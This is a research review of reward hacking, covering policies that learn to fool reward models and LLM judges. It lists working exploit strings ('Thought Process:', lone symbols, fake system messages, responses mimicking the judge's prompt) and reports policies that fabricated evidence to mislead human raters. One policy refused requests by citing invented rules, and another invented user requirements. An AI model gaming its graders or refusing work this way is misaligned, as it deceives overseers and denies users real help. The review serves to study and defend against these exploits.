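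A policy might not discover every such feature during training. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from six language models and found that only 1.6% contained an unsourced official quotation, but 14.8% claimed to have run a search. A policy like those six would therefore not need to discover this pretence by chance. However, Wang and colleagues did not train a policy, and their results cover only the Skywork-V2 family.

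### What it looks like in legal advice

Law is a good place to look for confident but empty text, because lawyers signal authority with citations and fixed phrases that most readers can't check. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) assembled 784 pairs of answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the sound answer in each pair. GPT-5-mini then rewrote it to add a single flaw while keeping the length almost the same, and law students reviewed the pairs.

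In one pair, a tenant with mould and broken heating has withheld rent and faces eviction. The sound answer explains the available defences and tells the tenant to gather evidence and file a response in court on time. The flawed answer gives most of the same defences but adds a fabricated Pennsylvania appeals case and a section of the California civil code, though the laws of both states are very unlikely to apply to the same flat. It also omits the advice about filing on time, although the question asked for procedural steps.

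Liu and colleagues ran eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on about 70 test pairs for each flaw. The table shows how often the models failed to score the sound answer higher.

| Flaw in the rewritten answer | Average failure rate | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Removes hedges such as "likely" or "generally" | 40% | 23–79% |
| Omits one part of a legal test | 38% | 21–54% |
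| Adds citations that do not support the point | 29% | 4–54% |
| Cites made-up cases | 23% | 2–66% |
| Rephrases the answer in heavier legal language | 22% | 13–39% |
| Replaces the answer with legal disclaimers | 13% | 1–36% |
| Assigns the burden of proof to the wrong party | 3% | 0–13% |

The reward models caught nearly every reversed burden of proof, a plain error on a point that legal texts state repeatedly. They did much worse when the flaw was a missing caveat or element, where every sentence may look fine. The 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama-3.2 caught all the reversed burdens but preferred the version without hedges in 79% of pairs. In legal advice, a hedge is often part of the correct answer because the outcome depends on the court or the facts.

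Most models still preferred the sound answer in most pairs, even when the other answer cited made-up cases. The failure rate varied widely between models. The smallest Skywork model preferred the answer with made-up cases in 66% of pairs, and the largest InternLM2 model did so in 2%. Liu and colleagues tested only fixed pairs, so these rates don't measure how often a policy in training would start inventing precedents.

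### Does training also make errors more convincing to people?

For a time, the best-known evidence that a confident wrong answer can beat a hesitant right one came from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training against a reward model that imitates human judgments. Two of the paper's experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its choice. One used a reward model built from human ratings of such arguments, and the other used a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. A third experiment trained a coding model without a learned reward model. It rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated the quick checks that human evaluators ran in a pilot study.

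Wen and colleagues then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs from before and after training, with bonuses for correct judgments. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Setting | Human approval | Human error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
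| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, readers did worse than chance. The model had made up evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, whereas after training the made-up evidence fitted the argument. One wrong answer about open-access publishing included invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

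In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the setup had given the question-answering model little chance of being right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but training cut them off at 482. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story. Wen and colleagues told them that this limited information was deliberate, though the original paper does not mention it.

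Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model and a Llama 3.1 policy, giving both the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. They then restored the truncation but kept the newer policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the run did not meet their test for reward hacking. However, a policy that is guessing between two options has little accuracy to lose, so its arguments may still have become more persuasive.

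The rerun weakens the case that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it fits the mechanism well. Without the story, the reward model could grade only how plausible an argument sounded, whereas supplying the story made being right a good way to raise the score. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, where truncation was milder and affected roughly a third of the prompts. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly that incentive would affect a model in realistic training.

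## How can a single token be graded as a correct answer?

A judge should be much harder to fool if it is given the correct answer. Maths and science questions often come with a reference answer, so the judge can read the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, then reply YES if the response matches the reference and NO if it doesn't. The policy earns a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO.

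A simple program could make the same comparison, but it would reject many correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on maths datasets. The answers they accepted were almost always correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. In one case the reference was π/4 and the rejected answer was 45°. On general science questions, the checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. A language model can recognise that π/4 and 45° are the same angle, which is why developers use one as the judge.

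### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) found the problem by accident while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as its judge. Early in the run, the smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and never recovered.

After training, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy 5,000 more questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and most of the rest with similar openings. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

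The judge made this mistake even on easy questions. In one example, Ali has $21 and Leila gives him half of her $100, so the reference answer is 71. The judge accepted the single word "Solution" as a correct response.

For the policy, giving up was a very good deal. Suppose that honest attempts are right half the time. Writing "Thought Process:" everywhere then raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. The run did have a KL penalty, but its weight β was only 0.01. Always giving one fixed response costs log(1/p) nats, where p is the starting policy's probability of giving it, so the switch pays off whenever

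0.4 > 0.01 · log(1/p)

which holds for any p above e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 in a billion billion. A penalty that weak can't keep the policy away from any response it is likely to stumble on.

### Ten master keys

Zhao and colleagues call such a response a master key, because the same few characters pass as the answer to many questions. Four of the ten they tested are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". None of them contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. They were found without an optimizer, unlike some of the phrases in later attacks.

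The questions came from five benchmarks:

- GSM8K, 1,319 grade-school maths problems
- MATH, 5,000 harder problems at high-school level
- AIME, 933 problems from an American maths competition, set between 1983 and 2024
- Multi-subject RLVR, 6,000 factual and commonsense questions
- NaturalReasoning, from which they took 5,000 open-ended questions

The prompt told the general-purpose judges to answer NO if a solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate across all keys and benchmarks, and its highest rate for any single key on any single benchmark.

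| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (fine-tuned for grading) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (fine-tuned for grading) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2025 or earlier. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried similar strings on newer judges, and some accepted almost none of them.

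A low average is not very reassuring, because a policy needs only one string that works on its training questions. General-Verifier has the second-lowest average in the table, yet it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems. The proprietary judges also failed on different benchmarks. On GSM8K, o1 accepted 17.6% of master keys and Claude 4 accepted 4.7%, but on AIME, o1 accepted only 0.4% and Claude 4 accepted 28.2%.

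Bigger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested the keys on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false-positive rate but was useless as a judge, because its agreement with GPT-4o on real answers was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion.

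### Do judges solve the problem themselves?

Zhao and colleagues offer a hypothesis for each part of that curve. The smallest model detects only that the two strings differ and outputs NO. Slightly larger models detect loose similarities but can't verify them, so they output YES too often. Models with 7 or 14 billion parameters can compare the strings properly. The largest models tend to solve the question themselves and compare their own result, instead of the policy's response, with the reference answer, so they output YES whenever they can solve the problem.

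Claude 4 sometimes ignored the instruction to compare answers and solved the question itself. That other judges do the same is a conjecture, which the researchers tested by deleting the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only a response and a reference answer and had nothing to solve. With Qwen2.5 72B, false positives fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. But on NaturalReasoning they fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must be contributing there. The maths results are also weak evidence that solving was the cause, since deleting the question might simply make the mismatch between "Solution" and "71" harder to overlook.

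Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues seems to be better evidence, although they ran it for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether judges would resist master keys if they reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. The table shows false-positive rates for a direct verdict and for reasoning with a vote. The two Llama figures for AIME with reasoning are averages of the ten keys' separate rates.

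| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

Reasoning helped in some cases and did great harm in others, so it is an unreliable defence. With reasoning, all four judges give the most false positives on the easiest benchmark and the fewest on the hardest. On AIME, the two small models give far fewer than the two large ones. We would expect this pattern if a judge works out the answer itself, finds that it matches the reference, and ignores the response.

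The direct verdicts fit this explanation less well. Both Llama models accepted more than 80% of master keys on AIME while replying with a single word, and it is hard to believe that they silently solved that many competition problems. They may just tend to answer YES when a response doesn't contradict the reference. Claude 4 had more false positives on the harder problems, the opposite of what the explanation predicts, even though it is the one judge that Zhao and colleagues observed solving questions. General-Verifier's standard prompt forbids it to solve the question, but that did not prevent the 87% false positive rate on AIME.

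A transcript from Huang and colleagues shows a verifier making the same error in another way. The question was a sum with the answer 0.3, and the response was only "{". In its written reasoning, the verifier filled in the missing number from the reference answer, described the response as the set {0.3}, and argued that this set is equivalent to the number 0.3. When the response was a long string of random characters, the same verifier copied out the string and declared it equivalent to the reference answer without comparing the two. So judges probably accept these responses for more than one reason.

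### A more accurate verifier that was easier to fool

Huang and colleagues studied what happens when a developer trains a verifier to improve it. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They had it grade answers, then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of the gradings that agreed with GPT-4o's.

This worked on fixed data. The researchers tested both versions of the verifier on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The verifier recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

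They then used each version to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO and no KL penalty. The rules graded every response first, and the verifier regraded those the rules rejected. This recovers correct answers in unusual formats, but it also sends every master key to the verifier.

Huang and colleagues obtained a reference reward by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and having GPT-4o grade the policy's answers. With the fine-tuned verifier, the proxy and reference rewards stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the proxy reward rose sharply and diverged from the reference reward. Towards the end of the run, the reference reward fell steeply and accuracy on the test benchmarks collapsed. Most of the exploiting responses were either a single symbol such as "{" or a long run of gibberish. GPT-4o can also be fooled by master keys, so the reference reward probably understates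 the damage.

This looks different from the smooth rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. If a reward model favors length, each added sentence raises the score a little, so a policy can drift into the exploit. A yes-or-no judge gives no partial credit for coming close to an accepted string such as "{", so the policy gains nothing until it happens to produce one. After that, GRPO can reinforce the string on every question where it works.

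The exploit appeared on all three datasets the researchers tried, as the next table shows. Each score comes from the run's best checkpoint, so a run that later collapses looks better than its final result. Scores in the first two rows are averages over six maths benchmarks, and those in the last row are from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training data | Before training | Rules only | Rules + fine-tuned verifier | Rules + General-Verifier | Rewards diverged with fine-tuned verifier |
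|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 | around step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (maths) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 | step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 | around step 200 |

On the science data, even the best checkpoint was slightly worse than the untrained policy. The original verifier was less accurate on fixed data, but it led to a score of 57.3 on DeepScaleR with no sign of exploitation.

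Huang and colleagues then measured how easy the verifiers were to fool. They wrote 13 kinds of worthless response and tried each on 471 problems. For the verifier they had trained, the success rates before and after fine-tuning were:

| Kind of response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority that the answer is correct ("adversarial prefix") | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Text posing as a system message | 1.7% | 32.5% |
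| Punctuation or symbols only | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Claim that the answer is correct, with a vague justification | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Average of all 13 kinds | 12.3% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning raised the average success rate but halved the rate for gibberish, which the policy exploited anyway. The original verifier had accepted symbols in nearly a quarter of cases, but the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to find that weakness.

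The comparison between untrained and trained verifiers is also confounded, because the paper reports that only the trained verifiers' prompt included the question. Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that including the question can greatly increase false positives, so some of the rise from 21.7% to 35% may come from the prompt rather than from fine-tuning. The collapse in training is real either way, since the policy was trained against the verifier and its prompt together.

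The same difference probably explains why the two papers seem to contradict each other. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 72B accepted only 1.2% of the worthless responses, and 0.4% of those made of symbols. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it accepted 66.8% of master keys. But Huang and colleagues left the question out of their prompt for untrained judges and told the judges to reject nonsensical answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, their false-positive rates on the maths benchmarks also fell to between 0 and 2.8%. A judge's false-positive rate depends on both the model and its prompt, so quoting it for the model alone can mislead by a factor of fifty.

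### Verifiers that output only a decision

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the worthless responses fooled the two xVerify models only 0.1% and 0.4% of the time on average. xVerify is a discriminative verifier, which outputs a decision directly, while a generative verifier first writes text, usually its reasoning.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why generative verifiers are easier to fool than models that only classify answers. First, a generative verifier's reasoning is an extra point of attack, because a response such as a confident claim of correctness can steer the text that leads to the verdict. For example, the verifier's reasoning led it to read a lone "{" as {0.3}. Second, a model that learns to write whole explanations may pick up many stylistic cues that are of little use to a model trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones.

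They also trained a policy against the larger xVerify model. The proxy and reference rewards never differed by more than 0.004, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems reached 21.7% at step 550, the highest in the run. That is encouraging, but it is a single run that lasted only about 100 steps beyond the point where the fine-tuned generative verifier failed.

The evidence doesn't show that leaving out the reasoning made the difference. In Zhao and colleagues' main tests, the general-purpose judges also had to answer with a bare YES or NO, and Llama 3 70B still accepted four in five master keys. Writing out reasoning first greatly reduced Llama 3 8B's false positives on AIME. Training against a generative verifier doesn't always lead to collapse. General-Verifier writes reasoning and accepted 7.7% of Huang and colleagues' worthless responses, yet the policies trained against it improved on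 all three datasets.

Yes-or-no rewards have also failed in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a binary judge that was used in 10 training runs on MATH. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps. The other five did not, so a single clean run with xVerify can't rule out collapse.

xVerify's robustness may owe as much to its training examples as to its output format. To separate the two, someone would have to train the same base model on the same examples, once with written reasoning and once without. Huang and colleagues did not make that comparison. Their advice to prefer discriminative verifiers is reasonable on what they found, but it rests on one model family.

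### Teaching a judge that an opening is not an answer

To repair this, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 non-answers to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers, in which the responses are genuine attempts at a question. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, such as "To solve the question, we start by understanding the relationship between multiples and factors." These sentences sound like the start of a good solution but contain no answer, so the team labelled them all NO. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set and called the results Master-RMs.

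The two repaired judges accepted master keys 0.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, and never more than 5.4% of the time for any combination of key and benchmark. They kept their accuracy on real answers. The smaller judge agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did (0.90 on the scale used above).

An earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, already had most of this improvement without the truncated openings. It was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the original 160,000 examples, and it accepted only 1.1% of master keys, against 12.6% for the base model under a general-purpose prompt. On the three maths benchmarks its rate was 0.1% or lower, which left the added negatives almost nothing to improve. They made more difference on NaturalReasoning, where Multi-sub RM averaged 5.2% and the repaired judges 0.7% and 3.6%. Multi-sub RM resisted master keys even though its training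 labels came from Qwen2.5 72B, which is easily fooled by them, presumably because Qwen had been grading real attempts when it produced those labels.

None of the ten master keys was in the repair data, so all ten count as unseen, but some resemble that data more than others. "Let's solve this problem step by step." is close to the truncated openings in the data, so resisting it is a modest achievement. A colon and the Japanese word for "solution" look nothing like those openings, so the low rates on these keys are better evidence that the judges learned a general rule about missing answers.

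Zhao and colleagues also found new keys by looking for phrases similar to three of the old ones. They tested six, including "mental process", "Thought experiment" and "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted on 50% of GSM8K problems. But they reported results for these six only with GPT-4o, not with the repaired judges. The ten original keys leave out several kinds of response that worked for Huang and colleagues, such as claims of authority, fake system messages and the gibberish that their policy produced during training. A judge trained to reject empty answers may still accept one containing instructions on what verdict to give.

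## What does a deliberate search for fooling responses find?

The master keys in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* came from a training accident and from trying similar strings. Other researchers search deliberately by generating many candidate responses, scoring them with the verifier and building on the ones that score best. They often look for a universal response, a fixed text that raises the score whatever the question.

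### One text for every question

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a short phrase that would raise a judge's score when added to the end of any text. Their judge, the 3-billion-parameter model FlanT5-xl, graded summaries and dialogue replies, either by scoring each text from 1 to 5 or by comparing two texts. Each search used at most 40 texts, and the researchers tested the resulting four-word phrase on new ones.

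| Quality being judged | Average score out of 5 | Chance of winning a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50% → 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50% → 57.1% |
| Dialogue, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50% → 53.9% |
| Dialogue, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50% → 54.1% |

When the judge scored texts individually, the phrase moved nearly every text to the top of its group, but it made little difference when the judge compared texts. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can raise a score by exploiting any kind of input that the judge wrongly rates as excellent, but to win comparisons it has to work against every text that might appear beside it. Some phrases also worked on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 without further search. They transferred best when the judge assessed dialogue continuity and less well when it assessed overall quality.

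Comparing responses did not reliably keep judges from being fooled. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that gives the same uninformative response to every question, and submitted it to three benchmarks judged by GPT-4. Two of these, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, compare each response with one from a reference model.

| Benchmark | Hand-made constant response | After automated search | Best verified model at the time |
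|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Constant responses that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful ones imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so the judge failed to identify which texts it was supposed to compare. The search did not use the benchmarks' questions, so the response it found was fully universal. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval was 76.9%, and the benchmark's correction for length bias added almost ten points because the response was short.

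The hand-made response won only 2.9% of comparisons when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was the judge, and 0.4% when the 70-billion-parameter version was. This may be because these models follow instructions less closely than GPT-4, which makes them harder to mislead with fake instructions. An automated search raised the win rates to 95.4% and 95.1%, so testing only the hand-made response would have made these judges look robust.

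Both groups tried to detect attacks by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. On summaries, Raina and colleagues' detector had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.70 to 0.74, which is weak because half the texts contained an attack and flagging every text would have scored 0.67. On dialogue, its score was as high as 0.82. Zheng and colleagues set their filter's threshold just high enough to pass all of GPT-4's normal answers, and the filter also passed the hand-made response. Keeping the judge's exact prompt secret didn't help much either. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, a response found by searching against reworded versions of the prompt won 92.1% of comparisons under the original prompt.

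### Judges and benchmarks since 2024

Newer judges reject many of the simple versions of these attacks. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) replaced students' answers with constant strings, including stock words, appeals for a good grade and fake instructions. The grader rejected more than 90% of them. However, the strings did not come from a search against that grader, so the test resembles Zheng and colleagues' first attempt on Llama 3.

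Searches still succeed against some judges. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used search to find short strings, appended them to wrong answers, and gave the judge the correct answer for reference. The false-positive rate was 58.1% for the Llama-based Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, and 0 to 23% for judges built on Qwen and Gemma. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) also found that judges, including a commercial evaluation platform from Alibaba, remained vulnerable, and that their robustness varied greatly with the prompt template.

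Arena-Hard now has a second version, which corrects for style and uses GPT-4.1 as one of its default judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored 89.6% on the new version's creative-writing questions with a Llama 3.1 policy of only 8 billion parameters. They had trained the policy with GRPO against a small reasoning judge, which they had trained to imitate the larger gpt-oss-120b, and had not set out to attack the benchmark.

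The policy's scores rose slowly for several hundred steps and then jumped. The policy had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule that forbade it, and declare that the refusal was correct. The researchers found this pattern in all 100 outputs they inspected. In their example, the user had asked for a short essay on habits that help people succeed, and gpt-oss-120b scored the refusal 9 out of 9.

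The judge's prompt already marked where the response began and ended and included an instruction to penalize manipulative content. Adding warnings about this specific pattern did not help. Because gpt-oss-120b also supplied the reference reward, the proxy and reference rewards rose together, and the usual sign of overoptimization never appeared.

Liu and colleagues trained another policy against a judge that compared responses in pairs. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4% and 86.8%). In its outputs, it invented user requirements that its own answer met and the other answer did not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine. So although pairwise comparison had resisted Raina and colleagues' short phrases, a policy can exploit it by misrepresenting the user's request.

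### Using disagreement between reward models

A search that only maximizes a reward model's score may return good responses as well as bad ones, so it needs a way to tell them apart. Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement between reward models. Two separately trained models tend to agree on responses like those in their training data, because similar examples constrain both, but they may generalize differently on unfamiliar responses. A response is therefore suspect if one model scores it above average and the other scores it very low. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy to produce such responses, and the policy fooled a synthetic target on every test prompt.

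Disagreement between reward models is a useful warning only when it is large. Bukharin and colleagues compared two reward models that differed only in the order of their training data, and measured quality with a stronger model's score. On ordinary responses, disagreement barely correlated with quality (−0.05). On responses from the adversarial policy, the correlation was −0.70.

They then attacked three leading reward models. Human annotators compared 50 pairs of responses per method, without knowing which method had produced which response. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored a response above an alternative that the annotators thought was better. The table also gives results for a policy trained in the ordinary way but for too long.

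| Target reward model | Adv-RM success | Over-trained policy's success | Odd responses that scored well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | Repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | Have no punctuation |

Each model had a different weakness. Attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak.

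When Llama 3 405B replaced the human annotators as the reference, the measured success rate against the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 83% to 24%. Bukharin and colleagues point out that adversarial responses may fool language model judges too. A developer who relied on that judge could have missed most of the successful adversarial responses.

The researchers also used the method to repair smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response marked as preferred and an adversarial response marked as rejected. Then they retrained the reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded.

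In ordinary training, policies trained against the repaired models also stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps. The main gain was stability, since the best quality reached during training rose only slightly in the synthetic experiments. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them. Two rounds also tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

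Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM may miss a bad response that all the reward models overrate, because the models don't disagree about it.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, didn't use a second reward model. They trained a policy with GRPO using only the target reward model's score, but altered the policy's outputs so that the reward model received gibberish. They didn't need a judge to confirm that the responses were bad, because any reader can see that gibberish doesn't answer the question.

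The researchers mainly attacked the top-ranked Llama-based Skywork model from Fein and colleagues' experiments. They tried two versions of the attack on 100 prompts, with eight responses to each, and compared every response with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They repeated this on the Qwen-based Skywork model.

| Response | Llama-based: mean reward | Llama-based: beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based: mean reward | Qwen-based: beats GPT-5 |
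|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answer | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimized gibberish, first version | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, second version | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

On the Llama-based model, the second version scored an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to odds of more than 200 billion to one in favour of the gibberish.

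The attack's high scores depend on particular patterns that the search had to find, not just on text being unlike the reward model's training data. Random tokens are about as unfamiliar as text can be, and they scored far below GPT-5's answers. The second version's gibberish also scored poorly before any optimization, averaging −18.15 on the Llama-based model and beating GPT-5 only 1.1% of the time.

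But such patterns could still be numerous. None of the baseline's 800 random sequences succeeded, so the true success rate is probably below 0.4%. However, each sequence was 2,048 tokens long, and even a tiny fraction of all possible sequences of that length would be an enormous number.

When Zhang and colleagues cut the first version's responses short, even those of 1,792 tokens averaged only about 7 points, well below GPT-5, while the full 2,048-token responses averaged more than 30. So the high scores also didn't come from one short fragment that worked wherever it appeared. A test that used only shorter pieces of the same text would have missed the problem.

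### What a failed search shows

After two rounds of retraining, Bukharin and colleagues' search found nothing more. This might mean that the reward model had few errors left, or only that this search could no longer find them. Their adversarial policy wrote natural language and relied on a second model disagreeing with the reward model, so its failure is little evidence that the reward model resists gibberish or has no errors in common with the second model. Zhang and colleagues did not try their attack on the repaired models.

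Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) show in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* how much the search budget matters. They trained a retriever, a model that scores how relevant a passage is to a query, to resist simple edits to characters and words. They then tried to push irrelevant passages to the top of the ranking with such edits. With a search of up to 8,192 candidates per passage, the training cut the success rate from 72% to 9%. With 16 times as many candidates, the training cut it only from 99.7% to 78%. The training made the model harder to attack in both cases, but the smaller search alone would have made it look almost safe.

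Resistance to one kind of attack also transfers poorly to others. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters, then edited rejected responses until the model scored them above the preferred one. Their strongest training against simple edits reduced the success rate of those edits from 93% to 30%. But when the search replaced words with others that a language model rated plausible in context, the success rate fell only from 99% to 95%. Combining four kinds of training gave broader protection. Word replacement then needed more steps but still succeeded 97% of the time.

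A larger or more accurate reward model is not necessarily harder to fool. Among three Llama-based Skywork models from the same series, simple edits fooled the 1-billion-parameter model 86% of the time, the 3-billion-parameter model 57% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 84% of the time.

### Would ordinary training find these responses?

Ordinary training is unlikely to find the kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues produced. Their attack had no KL penalty, and it turned the policy's fluent outputs into nonsense. A normal policy starts out fluent and would have to learn to write the nonsense itself.

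A rough calculation shows that the effect of the penalty depends on β. Suppose the starting policy gives each token of a gibberish response a probability of 1 in 20,000. Always writing that 2,048-token response then adds about 20,000 nats of KL divergence. With β = 0.01, the penalty is about 200 points, far more than the 26 points gained over a GPT-5 answer. With β = 0.001, it is about 20 points, so the gain would exceed the penalty. The real penalty may also be lower, because the successful responses were repetitive and a language model soon assigns a high probability to a repeated string.

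Even without a penalty, a fluent policy would almost never write 2,000 tokens of the right nonsense by chance at the start of training. The low scores of the shortened responses suggest that it may not learn to do so gradually either, since a response that contains most of a successful one can score worse than a normal answer.

This protection depends on how rare the fooling responses are. Huang and colleagues' policy, which had no KL penalty, partly collapsed into gibberish. But their verifier accepted about one in ten gibberish responses, so fooling it didn't require a precise pattern. Random tokens, by contrast, almost never fooled the Skywork models.

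Starting from a fluent policy also does not prevent fluent exploits. Chat models can already refuse requests, and the strategy that Liu and colleagues' policy learned built on that ability. They trained it without a KL penalty, but adding one might not have prevented the exploit. When they tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with a judge that did not reason, the policy exploited the judge at every setting.

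Making a reward model more resistant to artificial attacks seems to help ordinary training a little. Tamber and colleagues trained policies against an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model and against one given their combined training, both with a KL penalty. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the second policy's answers in 46% of comparisons and the first's in 40% to 43%, depending on the penalty weight. The second policy also tended to stay closer to its starting point.

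## Does flattering or persuading the judge work?

Not every exploit that training finds looks like nonsense. Liu and colleagues' policy refused requests in fluent English and declared its own refusals correct, and the judge gave it top marks. This kind of text works by persuasion. People often call all of it flattery, but it takes three forms, and each relies on a different error in the verifier:

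- Agreeing with or praising the user, usually called sycophancy, works if the verifier counts agreement as quality even when the user is wrong.
- Complimenting or appealing to the evaluator works if remarks addressed to the verifier affect the grade.
- Praising the response itself works if the verifier accepts a claim, such as "this derivation is complete", as evidence that the claim is true.

### Appeals to the judge

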